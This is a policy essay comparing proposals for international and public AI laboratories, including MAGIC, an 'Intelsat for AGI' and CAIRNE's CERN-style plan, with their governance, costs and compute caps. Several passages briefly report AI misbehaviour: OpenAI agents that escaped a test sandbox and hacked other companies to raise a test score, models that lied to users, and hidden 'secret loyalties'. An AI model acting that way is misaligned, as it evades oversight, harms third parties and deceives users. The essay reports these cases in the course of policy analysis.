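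Belfield also ranks the partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven properties. The partnership comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoidance of rivalry and resistance to misuse. It ranks below a national project on security and comes last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement, and he says there is no consensus among specialists. He also acknowledges that the F-35 programme, his model for the partnership, is notorious for overrunning its budget and schedule.

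Belfield departs from both CERN and MAGIC on China. Hausenloy and colleagues hoped that the United States and China might lead the consortium together. Belfield thinks a joint project between them is neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has too many military uses and the risk of espionage is too high. But a project without China leaves out a competitor, so the race that safety advocates want to stop could continue between two blocs. Belfield replies that the allies control most of the chip supply, which would give them a lead long enough to work carefully. This is reasonable for as long as the lead lasts. He adds that the allies could show China evidence about their training runs, as the United States and the Soviet Union showed each other evidence about their missiles.

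### An "Intelsat for AGI"

The most detailed recent plan comes from William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, through which governments began jointly running communications satellites in the 1960s. Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, said the model is appealing because it treats AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon or a science project.

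This project would build AGI and, eventually, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. It would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. Member states would ban frontier training outside the project, and other countries would have to stop their own frontier training to trade in AI products. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone, but major decisions such as releasing model weights would need wider agreement.

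MacAskill would use the monopoly in almost the opposite way from MAGIC, which would wait for proof before each advance. His project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as any that would otherwise take place, and he accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. In exchange, the developers would be far enough ahead to pause for months at the most dangerous moments without fear of being overtaken. His plan is riskier if the dangerous abilities appear while the project is still building its lead, and the leaders would also have to agree to stop just when success seemed close.

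The proposal is as concerned with preventing a dictatorship as with preventing AI from escaping human control. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have a switch to shut the centres down. If the technology allows, the founders would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them, so that using the model would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These safeguards would make it hard for an American president to seize the project secretly. They offer less protection against an open seizure, since troops could take over the data centres on American soil and engineers could remove the switches.

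MacAskill argues that shared costs and pressure from other countries could persuade Washington to accept such limits. The Netherlands, for instance, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and could threaten to withhold them. He admits that many such threats look unlikely today. They would become more credible if leaders believed that AI was about to start improving itself very rapidly, because countries without a share in the project would then fear losing all their power. He thinks an international project is more likely in that situation, but he does not think that situation is more likely than the alternative.

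The plan includes a draft treaty in plain English. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can, and leaves doubtful cases to a committee of experts. The arrangement would be temporary, and members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

### Hogarth's island and the twenty-year ban

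Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, proposed a sealed laboratory before MAGIC did. He outlined it in the *Financial Times* in April 2023, in an essay that Longreads (2023) summarised as a case for slowing the race to AGI. Experts could try to build what he called "God-like AI" on an "Island", a single secure facility cut off from outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and a system could leave the island only after its makers had proved it safe. MAGIC adds thresholds, chip controls and a treaty to a similar plan.

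Hogarth soon had a chance to act on his concerns as chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute. The government had chosen the cheapest and least intrusive response to those concerns, an institute that tests companies' models but has no power to ban them.

In *A Narrow Path* (2024), ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti leads, proposed a stricter plan than MAGIC. It asks governments to prohibit superintelligence for twenty years and use the time to build international institutions, including a joint laboratory that would build and study powerful models below the forbidden level. MAGIC sets no minimum period, and its scientists could move towards superintelligence whenever they had convincing evidence of safety. ControlAI's plan therefore relies less on scientists' judgement.

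### Calls for checks in 2026

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, is the industry's most prominent supporter of a joint laboratory. When an interviewer at Davos asked in January 2026 whether he would favour a pause in building larger models if every other company agreed, he replied, "I think so," according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He said he had always dreamed that scientists would work together in an international equivalent of CERN as AGI came near, but that this would need agreement around the world. Fortune (2026) reported that he told an audience in April that more international coordination was necessary, though "very hard with geopolitics as it is today".

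By July, Hassabis was promoting a more modest plan. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, describes an American-led standards body that would examine frontier models before release and could slow the whole industry if necessary. It would not build models itself. FINRA is the organisation through which American stockbrokers police themselves under government supervision. AI companies would fund the proposed body and technical experts would staff it, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026) reported that in August Hassabis was giving up the daily running of Google DeepMind and using the move to press for independent oversight.

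The change makes practical sense because one country can set up a standards body with the companies it already has, whereas the joint laboratory Hassabis described needs the consent of rivals who distrust each other. But the standards body would leave the companies in competition and would inspect a model only when its makers were ready to sell it. Hausenloy and colleagues objected to such late inspection.

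Others who fear superintelligence have also pursued alternatives to a joint laboratory. Bengio, a co-author of the 2023 paper on international institutions, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. The AI Futures Project, an American research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A slowdown that long would need inspectors and probably control over chips. Belfield's first three institutions would supply both without a new laboratory.

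Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, gives the CERN for AI a low "policy readiness level" in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He thinks the biggest obstacle is that nobody has produced a detailed proposal showing why taking part would be in the interest of companies and governments. MacAskill's draft treaty comes closest, because it includes contracts for existing companies and an American majority. But Forethought presents the draft as work in progress in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), and does not currently plan to continue that line of research.

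## Whether CERN's treaty, funding and single site suit AI

CAIRNE has described in the most detail what an AI laboratory would have to copy from CERN. Its leaders, Hoos and Irgens, name six attributes behind CERN's success and complain that the European Commission's gigafactories and research programmes bear little resemblance to them.

| CERN's attribute | What it should secure for an AI laboratory |
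| --- | --- |
| A treaty between governments | Political legitimacy and financial stability |
| Independence from industry, single states and the Commission, with public money only | Decisions that private interests cannot bend |
| A scientific and a political delegate from each state | A balance between ambition and what governments will accept |
| Large, stable, long-term funding | Projects that outlast the governments that began them |
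| One site | Enough people, money and machines in one place to solve hard problems |
| Scientists who return home | Knowledge and contacts for every member state |

Most of the list suits a laboratory for long-term science much better than one that has to keep pace with companies. CAIRNE's plans have described both kinds of laboratory at different times.

### The treaty and the independence it buys

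A treaty gives a laboratory legal privileges and direct contributions from governments, and Chatham House thinks these make it better protected from political pressure than any national laboratory. But *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) says that CERN's members commit to funding it for only seven years, after which they are in theory free to leave. They have stayed for decades because they were satisfied with what they got, and a new AI laboratory could not rely on that goodwill before it had produced anything.

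Treaties also take time. CERN's came into force two years and nine months after the UNESCO meeting that started the process. If governments had begun when LAION opened its petition in March 2023 and moved at the same pace, their treaty would have taken effect at the end of 2025, when GPT-4 was already obsolete.

Some critics doubt that governments could create another institution like CERN. For *How to lobby for large international science projects*, Rüland interviewed people who called the CERN label misleading because today's politics differ so much from those of CERN's founding. Hoos and Irgens reply that the situation is remarkably similar because Europe is again losing scientists to America and no European country can match the leading powers alone. They are right about the motive, but in 1951 there was no European Union with its own research budget. Ministers today would have to explain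 why they were paying for a second institution outside it.

CAIRNE's demand for public money alone is stricter than CERN's current practice. Slashdot's *Ex-Google CEO Funds AI Research at Europe's Top Physics Hub CERN* describes a donation from the Schmidts as the first private gift for pure research there, and a CERN brochure mentions private donors as a possible source of money for its next collider. An AI laboratory has more reason than CERN to refuse private money, because a technology investor gains little from influencing a search for new particles but could gain a great deal from influencing which AI models a public laboratory builds.

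### Two delegates and one vote

According to CERN's *Our Governance*, each member state sends two delegates to the CERN Council, one for the government and one for the country's scientists, but has only one vote. Because the two share a vote, the scientific delegate has to persuade the government delegate. This works in particle physics because the scientists usually agree on the next machine before they ask for it. According to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026), the Council consulted physicists for several years before asking CERN's management in May 2026 to prepare a decision on a new accelerator, and it hopes to decide by 2028.

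AI researchers have no such agreement. ELLIS, a rival European network of AI researchers, campaigned for linked institutes modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. Rüland found that ELLIS had no interest in supporting CAIRNE's plan, since the two plans would draw on the same limited EU funds. Scientific delegates from ELLIS and CAIRNE might therefore advise their governments to build different laboratories. If such a council took as long to choose computers as CERN's takes to choose accelerators, the chips would be out of date by the time it voted.

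Science|Business' *Call for the EU to build publicly funded cutting-edge artificial intelligence* (2024) reports Hoos's suggestion that a group of scientists, including social scientists, could lead the project. That would speed up research decisions, but governments would still decide how much to spend, and the size of the computer largely determines which AI research is possible.

### Machines that last four years

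CERN's Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008 and should remain useful until the late 2030s. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of AI chips at four years. At that rate, an AI laboratory would have to buy its main instrument, the chips, seven times over the collider's lifetime.

Regularly replacing the chips in a CERN for AI would cost more than CERN's members contribute each year. The shares listed in CERN's *Member States' Contributions* imply a total of about 1.23 billion Swiss francs for 2026, or roughly €1.3 billion. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wants a CERN for AI to begin with €13 billion worth of chips. Replacing them every four years would cost €3.25 billion a year at the same prices, two and a half times the total contributions of CERN's members.

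The short life of AI chips strengthens the case for CAIRNE's fourth attribute. A finished collider remains even if a state stops paying, but an AI laboratory that loses its funding would be left with ageing chips within a few years. CERN expects to pay most of the 15 billion francs for its next collider from its regular yearly budget. An AI laboratory would need a much larger budget that was just as steady.

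Chatham House points out that governments can add chips in stages, whereas a half-built collider is useless. CFG adds that if the research fails, the laboratory can rent its computers to companies and universities, so the states would recover part of their money. They would recover less each year as newer chips came on the market.

### One site for the people or for the chips

Critics of CAIRNE's plan, including members of ELLIS, argue that AI needs no central site because researchers can use computers located in other countries. Physicists, by contrast, have to bring their detectors to the place where the particles collide.

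They are right about ordinary research but less so about very large training runs. The chips in these runs constantly exchange results, and CFG warns that scattering them across all member states would slow the work too much. It proposes one place for the researchers and between one and five campuses for the computers, joined by fast optical links. Even a fifth of the planned chips, on one campus, could have handled training runs as large as those leading companies were preparing in 2024. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) notes that developers have already split some runs between data centres, though they usually avoid doing so because of the delays.

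In an interview with Scholl, in *We need a CERN for AI in Europe*, Hoos argued for a single site mainly on the grounds that scientists exchange ideas more easily when they are close together, as the pandemic had made clear. He also wanted smaller computers in each country to support the central one. CFG points to San Francisco, which attracts 17 percent of the world's venture capital for AI, more than twice as much as the whole EU. Concentration helps San Francisco, but researchers there also benefit from having dozens of competing employers and can change jobs without moving house. A single public laboratory would bring researchers together without giving them that choice of employers.

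In June 2025, CERN and three other European research organisations, which work in molecular biology, astronomy and materials science, answered a Commission consultation. Their response, *A European Strategy for AI in science* (CERN, EMBL, ESO and ILL, 2025), recommends a research council and a federation of centres that would use the computers of the EU's AI factories. Some of the centres would be inside existing organisations. The four could host some of them, so they have an interest in the recommendation. Still, CERN did not ask for an AI laboratory modelled on itself, and its leaders evidently do not think AI for science needs everything in one place.

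Rüland suggests that combining a hub with a network would give more politicians a reason to vote for the plan, because more regions would benefit. But those politicians may then spread the money so thinly that no part of the network has enough. CFG gives the example of a project in which 16 EU countries are to share less than €100 million to train models in their own languages.

### Scientists with better offers

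CERN has few competitors for its staff, because anyone who wants to study the most energetic collisions has to work with it. According to slides from CERN (2017), it had about 3,200 staff and fellows, plus some 13,000 associated scientists, engineers and technicians from other institutions who came to use its machines. AI researchers who want to train the largest models can go to a company instead, and Hoos acknowledged in Scholl's interview that industry offers more data, more computing power, many more good colleagues and higher pay.

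Hoos hopes enough people care about more than money. He told Science|Business that probably every one of his doctoral students could earn much more at an American technology company. This is encouraging, though his students are a favourable sample because they have already chosen to do a doctorate. A laboratory also needs engineers who have built clusters of 100,000 chips, and nearly all of them work in industry. In another article, the Centre for Future Generations urges the Commission to be brave enough to hire them. It also urges the Commission to recruit famous scientists who would attract others, as the British AI safety institute did with Geoffrey Irving and the American one did with Paul Christiano.

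CFG also budgets for competitive pay, allowing an average of €500,000 a year for each of 3,000 staff, or €4.5 billion over three years. These salaries would narrow the gap with companies for most jobs, although CFG reports that companies have offered leading researchers millions of dollars in shares. They would also cause resentment at universities, where professors would earn a fraction of what their colleagues on secondment were paid.

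CAIRNE's sixth attribute is that visitors return home. CERN's visitors go back to their universities because that is where the jobs in particle physics are, but a visitor who had spent three years training large models would have other choices. In the figures CFG cites, 71 percent of AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe still work there, and more than 13 percent have left for the United States. Most visitors would probably stay in Europe, though some would join companies, and CFG suspects that the very best are the most likely to leave. Rotation also deprives the laboratory of each departing group's knowledge of what went wrong in the last training run.

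### A product that people want to buy

CERN's members have rarely had to argue about who will profit from a discovery. The Higgs boson, a particle CERN discovered in 2012, has no market price. Hoos and Irgens stress that CERN's founders cared about atomic technology, economic recovery and sovereignty, so its field did not seem harmless or useless at the time. But the founders gave CERN the part of nuclear science furthest from reactors and bombs, and no part of general-purpose AI is similarly far from its applications.

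An AI laboratory would need rules that CERN has managed without. Petropoulos and colleagues want it to license models, develop commercial applications and share products and revenue fairly among the states and companies that paid for it. Every member would then have a reason to steer research towards its own industries. Manufacturers seeking safer robots, small firms seeking cheap models and scientists seeking new methods would all compete for the same chips. Science|Business warned that a project overloaded with such demands might satisfy nobody and never be built.

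Europe's record with public alternatives to commercial technology is mixed. Quaero, a Franco-German attempt to build a rival to Google Search in the 2000s, failed, and Gaia-X, a European data infrastructure meant to compete with Amazon's, ran years late. Hoos thinks these experiences have made Commission officials too timid. He, CLAIRE and euRobotics all cite Airbus as a success, and it is a better precedent than CERN for a laboratory meant to take customers from American firms. But Airbus is a company that sells aircraft, chooses its own staff and has owners who want a profit, so it lacks most of the six attributes.

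### A treaty or a Joint Undertaking

CFG commissioned a legal comparison of six existing models, including CERN and the European Research Council. The comparison favoured a Joint Undertaking, a body under Article 187 of the EU treaty through which the EU, states and often companies run a programme together. The EU already has one for supercomputers, EuroHPC.

The main attraction of the EuroHPC model is speed. EuroHPC began operating ten months after the Commission proposed it, while Petropoulos and colleagues expect a new treaty organisation to suffer "untenable delays". However, a quick legal start does not guarantee a working institution. In the period covered by the EU auditors' report for 2023, EuroHPC recruited only 21 more people, bringing its staff to 36. It blamed a shortage of administrators and the difficulty of finding specialists.

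Either route would let the founders pay staff well. CERN's salaries are exempt from national income tax. A Joint Undertaking can also set its own terms of employment, but EuroHPC voluntarily adopted restrictive hiring conditions and nationality requirements. Petropoulos and colleagues say a CERN for AI must avoid doing the same. States would have to write the freedom to hire into the founding rules, since a new body under pressure to open quickly will tend to copy existing rules.

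The two routes differ most on independence. EuroHPC's members are the Commission, 35 states and three private associations, according to Bas and Acelas. About €3 billion of its €7 billion budget for 2021 to 2027 comes from the EU, a similar amount from the participating countries and €900 million from the private members. A Joint Undertaking can keep companies out by having only public bodies on its board, but it cannot easily be independent of the Commission, which proposes its founding regulation and provides much of its money. A treaty organisation would also let Britain or Switzerland join as founders on equal terms, whereas EuroHPC admits non-EU countries through their association with EU programmes.

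In January 2024 Hoos thought a Joint Undertaking might work if scientists led it rather than Commission officials. By February 2026 he and Irgens wanted a coalition of states to found the laboratory instead. In between, the Commission had used CERN's name for its gigafactories, which probably lowered their trust in the Commission.

Whether a treaty or a Joint Undertaking is better depends on the laboratory's purpose. CLAIRE's original hub, meant for research across the whole of AI, would lose little by waiting three years for a treaty, and its scientists would gain independence. A laboratory that has to offer hospitals a better model than American companies do would spend most of a chip's lifetime waiting to open, so a Joint Undertaking makes more sense. States that insist on a treaty could start work before it takes effect, as CERN's founders did. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when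 you look*, credits most of that early work to Edoardo Amaldi, who ran a provisional organisation as General Secretary until the treaty took effect.

### What each plan would cost

The proposals' estimated costs differ by a factor of a hundred, partly because they cover different things. Schuhmann, in *Democratizing AI through community organizing*, priced only a computer. CLAIRE and euRobotics priced a continental programme, and CFG priced a laboratory, including its staff and electricity. heise online's *EU plans AI gigafactories* describes the EU's official plan for sites about as large as LAION's.

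| Plan | Date | Cost | What the money buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLAIRE's hub and network | 2018 | About €10 billion over at least ten years | A computer centre, laboratories and visiting scientists |
| LAION's supercomputer | 2023 | $1–5 billion | At least 100,000 accelerators |
| CLAIRE and euRobotics' moonshot | November 2023 | €100 billion from 2024 to 2029 | A hub, a network and trustworthy generative AI by 2030 |
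| Hoos's public model | January 2024 | "Small billions" of euros | One AI system, with salaries and computers |
| CFG's CERN for AI | 2024 | €30–35 billion over three years | 400,000 accelerators on up to five campuses, and 3,000 staff |
| The Commission's gigafactories | February 2025 | A €20 billion fund, plus private money | Four sites with about 100,000 chips each |
| CERN | 2026 | About €1.3 billion a year | The existing laboratory and its accelerators |

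The hardware estimates agree more closely than the totals. LAION's upper figure works out to $50,000 per chip, and the gigafactory fund to €50,000. CFG's plan works out to about €61,000 per chip, including the network, buildings and cooling. These prices are plausible for their time. CLAIRE's €100 billion figure is the outlier. Two months after CLAIRE published it, Hoos was speaking of "small billions" for a single model.

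Among the advocates, only CFG itemises its budget. Its total of €31.5 billion consists of €13 billion for chips, €5 billion for the connections between them, €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling, €4.5 billion for staff, €1.5 billion for energy and €1 billion for other running costs. The energy figure looks too high, though correcting it would hardly change the total. CFG assumes 470 megawatts of equipment in use 80 percent of the time, a quarter more power for cooling and other overheads, and a price of 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, which gives about €0.9 billion over three years.

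CFG's laboratory would cost €10.5 billion a year, eight times as much as CERN. CLAIRE and euRobotics put their plan at twelve times CERN's budget. Europe already spends an average of €1 billion a year on public supercomputers through EuroHPC (€7 billion over seven years), which is close to CERN's budget. But that money supports many machines and many kinds of science, and in 2024 EuroHPC capped its investment in any one AI factory at €400 million. If CERN's members spent their whole yearly contribution on chips at CFG's price, leaving nothing for salaries or electricity, they could install about 21,000 a year. If each chip lasted four years, they would have about 85,000 in service, fewer than LAION asked for in 2023.

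Microsoft said in January 2025 that it would spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year, more than twice CFG's three-year budget. CFG chose its 470 megawatts so that the laboratory could compete with the leading companies by 2026. But in 2024, as CFG's report mentions, Amazon bought a data-centre site with a dedicated one-gigawatt nuclear plant. The plant could power almost a million AI chips, more than twice as many as CFG's laboratory would have. OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly planning a five-gigawatt site, to open between 2028 and 2030.

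CFG, however, wants several research programmes on neglected ways to make AI trustworthy, and never intended to compete with the companies using their own methods. Petropoulos and colleagues point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that caught up with its American rivals using far fewer resources. These are good arguments for a public laboratory but weaker ones for buying 400,000 accelerators at the start. If nobody yet knows which neglected idea will work, governments could begin with a budget closer to CERN's, test many ideas on smaller machines, and pay for a large training run once one of them showed enough promise.

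## Adding a public lab or replacing the private ones

The two families' goals differ most over the companies that already build frontier models. A public-interest laboratory would compete with these companies, and its advocates, including LAION, worry about concentration and hope that an open rival would weaken the companies' hold on the technology. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis see competition between developers as the danger, so MAGIC would take frontier development away from the companies altogether and concentrate it in one institution.

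The milder safety plans, such as the AI Safety Project of 2023, would leave the companies in place. The conflict is sharpest with MAGIC, Hogarth's island and MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", which all include exclusivity.

### LAION's case against slowing down

LAION's argument against the moratorium proposed in March 2023, as set out in its petition on openPetition, has four steps:

1. A slowdown would not stop everyone. Some companies or states would carry on.
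2. Those that carried on would be secretive and perhaps malicious, so the technology would advance "in the dark".
3. The slowdown would hold back public researchers, who are the people most likely to examine advanced systems openly.
4. An open laboratory with its own safety researchers could find the dangers and design countermeasures without slowing progress.

The claim that some developers would carry on is convincing for a voluntary moratorium, the only kind anyone could offer in 2023. It is weaker for a limit that governments enforce, because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which are both hard to hide.

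Fast development can also be hidden from the public. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Although nobody had slowed OpenAI down, the public still depended on the company to disclose the incident.

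LAION's third step conflates training new models with studying existing ones. Under a limit on larger training runs, researchers could still examine every model they can already download, and they would have more time before the next one replaced it. They are held back by a lack of access to the companies' weights and training data, which is a good reason to build a public laboratory but not a reason to go faster.

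### MAGIC's case for a monopoly

The argument for MAGIC starts from the safety tax and has three steps:

1. Less safe systems win in a competitive market. For example, a model with a direct internet connection is more useful and also harder to contain.
2. A developer that slows down alone loses its lead, and a less careful rival takes its place.
3. Only an institution without rivals can therefore afford to wait until it has proof of safety.

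Many people inside the companies now accept the second step. Axios calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which every laboratory might prefer that all slow down, but each loses if it slows down alone. There is some evidence on the other side. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the July break-in had forced the company to pause training. Anthropic has delayed part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced this and other measures. So a company can stop briefly without ruin, but one morning of trading is weak evidence about the effects of a year-long pause.

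The claim that competition favours unsafe systems is more disputed. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists ways rivalry can improve safety. Companies examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he encourages it by asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages.

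Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and he now wants Congress to pass a law, which suggests that the race to the top is not enough. Customers have also been less demanding than Forethought hoped. In the replies to a copy of Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's Forethought essay, *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, one reader noted that several companies had released models that blatantly lied to users, and that many people, including the reader, had switched to them anyway because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this counted against relying on customers, but added that a government-led project would probably not be much better by default.

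The last step is the weakest. If the law made every developer wait, none would fall behind by waiting, and no monopoly would be necessary. The precedents that Hausenloy and colleagues cite support this alternative. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and manufacturers moved to safer ones. Governments also forced leaded petrol off the market, and unleaded petrol, which had been less competitive at first, eventually overtook it. In both cases, governments banned the dangerous product and let companies compete to make the safer one, rather than handing production to a single global producer.

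MAGIC's supporters could reply that regulators in those cases knew which product was dangerous and had a substitute ready. No general-purpose AI design is yet known to be safe, and Hausenloy and colleagues admit there is little evidence for the designs they favour. A regulator would have to judge each new model without knowing exactly what to look for. This is a better argument for a monopoly than the argument about competition.

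### Whether a public laboratory would speed up the race

One reader who replied to Davidson and Hadshar compared developing AGI to drawing balls from an urn. Some balls are safe systems and some are disasters, and each additional project means more draws. The reader thinks destruction is easier than defence, so a safe system that arrives three months before a dangerous one would offer little protection.

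Suppose, for illustration, that each project has a 5 percent chance of producing a disaster and that these risks are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* projects produces a disaster is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5 percent for one project, 22.6 percent for five and 26.5 percent for six. A public laboratory that joined five companies already at the frontier would therefore add about four percentage points to the risk.

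The calculation probably overstates the effect, because developers' risks are not independent. Developers use similar methods, so if those methods produce a dangerous system at one company, they are likely to do so at the others, and a sixth project adds little to the overall risk.

Davidson answered that one good laboratory might also make the others safer. It might find and share a way to make AI systems reliably do what their makers intend. It might show by experiment that ordinary training produces models that seek power, which would alarm other developers into checking their own models. Or it might work out safety practices that a company could follow and still make money. The reader put the chance that each achievement would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe at 75 percent for the first, 30 percent for the second and 20 percent for the third, but doubted that a company would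 give such valuable knowledge to its competitors.

A public laboratory fits Davidson's argument better than any company does, because it has no market share to protect and LAION wants its safety research to be available to everyone. For safety advocates, this is the best reason to build one. But to make safety discoveries, its scientists would need models advanced enough to show the problems, and Davidson later wrote that two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six. By that estimate, adding another frontier developer would make things worse.

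How much a public laboratory would speed up the AI race depends on how close it gets to the frontier. If its models were two years behind, it would put little pressure on the leading companies, and its training runs would create few dangers that the companies had not already created. If it caught up, the companies would have another competitor. LAION's plan would therefore speed up the race roughly to the extent that it achieved its aim of matching the best commercial models. CLAIRE's original hub would speed it up much less, because its scientists were to work on many kinds of AI and had no commercial model to match.

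Even if a public lab trailed the private companies, its free models would take customers from their older products, and the companies would depend even more on having the newest models. That could push them to release new models sooner, though it would also leave them less money for training.

### Who would restrain a monopoly

Davidson and Hadshar asked what would happen if all Western AGI development took place in one project. They expected this to reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because governments could also reduce it through regulation and teams inside the project might still compete.

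They found the effect on the race with China hard to predict. A single American project could combine all the companies' chips and build a larger lead, giving it more time to slow down when the work became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects or by trying harder to steal the American weights. American leaders who created the project to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause. MAGIC avoids this problem only if China joins, as Hausenloy and colleagues hope it will.

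The effect on security is just as uncertain. In one reader's example, a spy has a 50 percent chance of breaking into a single project. If the spy divides the same effort among three projects, the chance of breaking into each might fall to 33 percent, but the chance of breaking into at least one rises to 70 percent. Forethought accepts that a single project would be harder to steal from, but it would also attract more serious attacks, possibly before its defences were ready.

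A monopoly would more clearly concentrate power. Today, if a company hid a dangerous result, experts at other companies would have the skill and motive to expose it. A monopoly would remove those outside experts. It would also make it easier to give a model what Davidson and Hadshar call secret loyalties, hidden tendencies to serve its developers or some small group. Without competitors forcing it to sell its best systems, a monopoly could keep them for itself and the government that controlled it.

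The founders could write rules that limit the monopoly's right to lobby or to invest in the media, or that require it to let many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought objects that these limits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so a powerful project could drop them later. Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan that came close to solving this problem. Their best guess was that a single project would do more harm than good, though they stressed how uncertain they were.

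That guess depends heavily on how likely people think AI is to escape human control. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from badly aligned AI below 10 percent, a lower estimate than many in the field give. Someone who put it at 50 percent could accept their whole account of monopoly and still prefer a monopoly, because human dictatorship would seem the smaller danger.

MAGIC differs from the project they analysed because many states would own it, and no single president could give it orders. But under its secrecy rules, the governments responsible for restraining it would know little about what it was doing. Few independent experts could help them, because after several years of a ban, hardly anyone outside MAGIC would have worked on such systems. MacAskill's shutdown switches and divided weights are more promising, since they would let member states stop the project without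 understanding its research.

A monopoly might also make mistakes that no competitor was there to correct. Some of Davidson and Hadshar's readers disagreed about nuclear fusion, the field of ITER, one of the models for the AI Safety Project. One argued that many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s, until supporters of a single large reactor design won most of the public money and progress became very slow. Another thought that fusion had been waiting for better magnets and materials, and that money was concentrated because the problem was hard. If the first reader is right, MAGIC could spend years on the wrong safe design. Its supporters want slower progress towards AGI, but this would also delay the safety work that MAGIC is meant to do.

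Forethought suggests narrowing the monopoly so that the central project carries out only the initial, most expensive training and the safety tests. The project would then have to give several private companies access to models nearly as good as its best, for them to adapt and sell. Customers could still choose among suppliers, but all the suppliers would depend on the central project for their models.

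### A public model under MAGIC's cap

The EU has used a competition to commission an open model with more than 400 billion parameters. Public-interest advocates want this kind of model, but MAGIC's rules would almost certainly make it illegal.

A common rule of thumb for estimating the size of a training run is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To process one token, the computer multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. If the model has exactly 400 billion parameters and its developers train it on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

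6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 36 times MAGIC's suggested cap of 10²⁴. At the speed assumed earlier, LAION's 100,000 chips would finish the run in just over ten days.

The developers could use far less computation by building a "mixture of experts". This kind of model consists of many smaller parts, and for each token it uses only a few of them. All 400 billion parameters still take up space in the computer's memory, but only the active ones require arithmetic. With 40 billion active parameters, the estimate falls to a tenth:

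6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Even this version is 3.6 times over the cap. The number of tokens and the share of active parameters are illustrative but realistic assumptions. In 2024, Meta trained its open-weight Llama 3.1, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for each token, on about 15 trillion tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about as many tokens to train DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

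To stay under the cap while training on 15 trillion tokens, the European developers could use at most about 11 billion active parameters. If they kept all 400 billion active, they could train on only about 420 billion tokens, roughly one per parameter, which would waste most of the model's capacity.

Many existing models also exceed MAGIC's cap. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times the cap, so the number above the cap itself must be considerably higher.

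Banning the European model would do little for safety while anyone can download Llama 3.1, which took about as much computation to train. MAGIC's supporters could answer that training methods have improved, so a new model of the same size would be more capable. They could also say that other countries would ignore a cap from which Europe had exempted itself. Both points are fair, but they are reasons to choose the threshold carefully. If it were 10²⁶ FLOP, the European model would be legal in either version. A public laboratory could then coexist with MAGIC if it stayed behind the frontier, but LAION's could not, because it was meant to match the best models.

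### Slowing down without a joint laboratory

Many more people began to call for restraint in 2026, but most did not ask for a joint laboratory. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing all frontier AI development.

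In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the newsletter writer thezvi reprinted the letter in full and stressed that its signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. This position helped them win support from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that considers superintelligence likely to be fatal, criticized the letter because he thought it played down the danger. He also doubted that security measures could contain a self-improving system.

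In September, state lawmakers behind three American AI safety laws went further. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they urged the companies to coordinate a slowdown because they thought nothing else was likely to prevent a catastrophe. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, warned that this could raise antitrust problems, because agreements between rivals to hold back their products are generally suspect under competition law.

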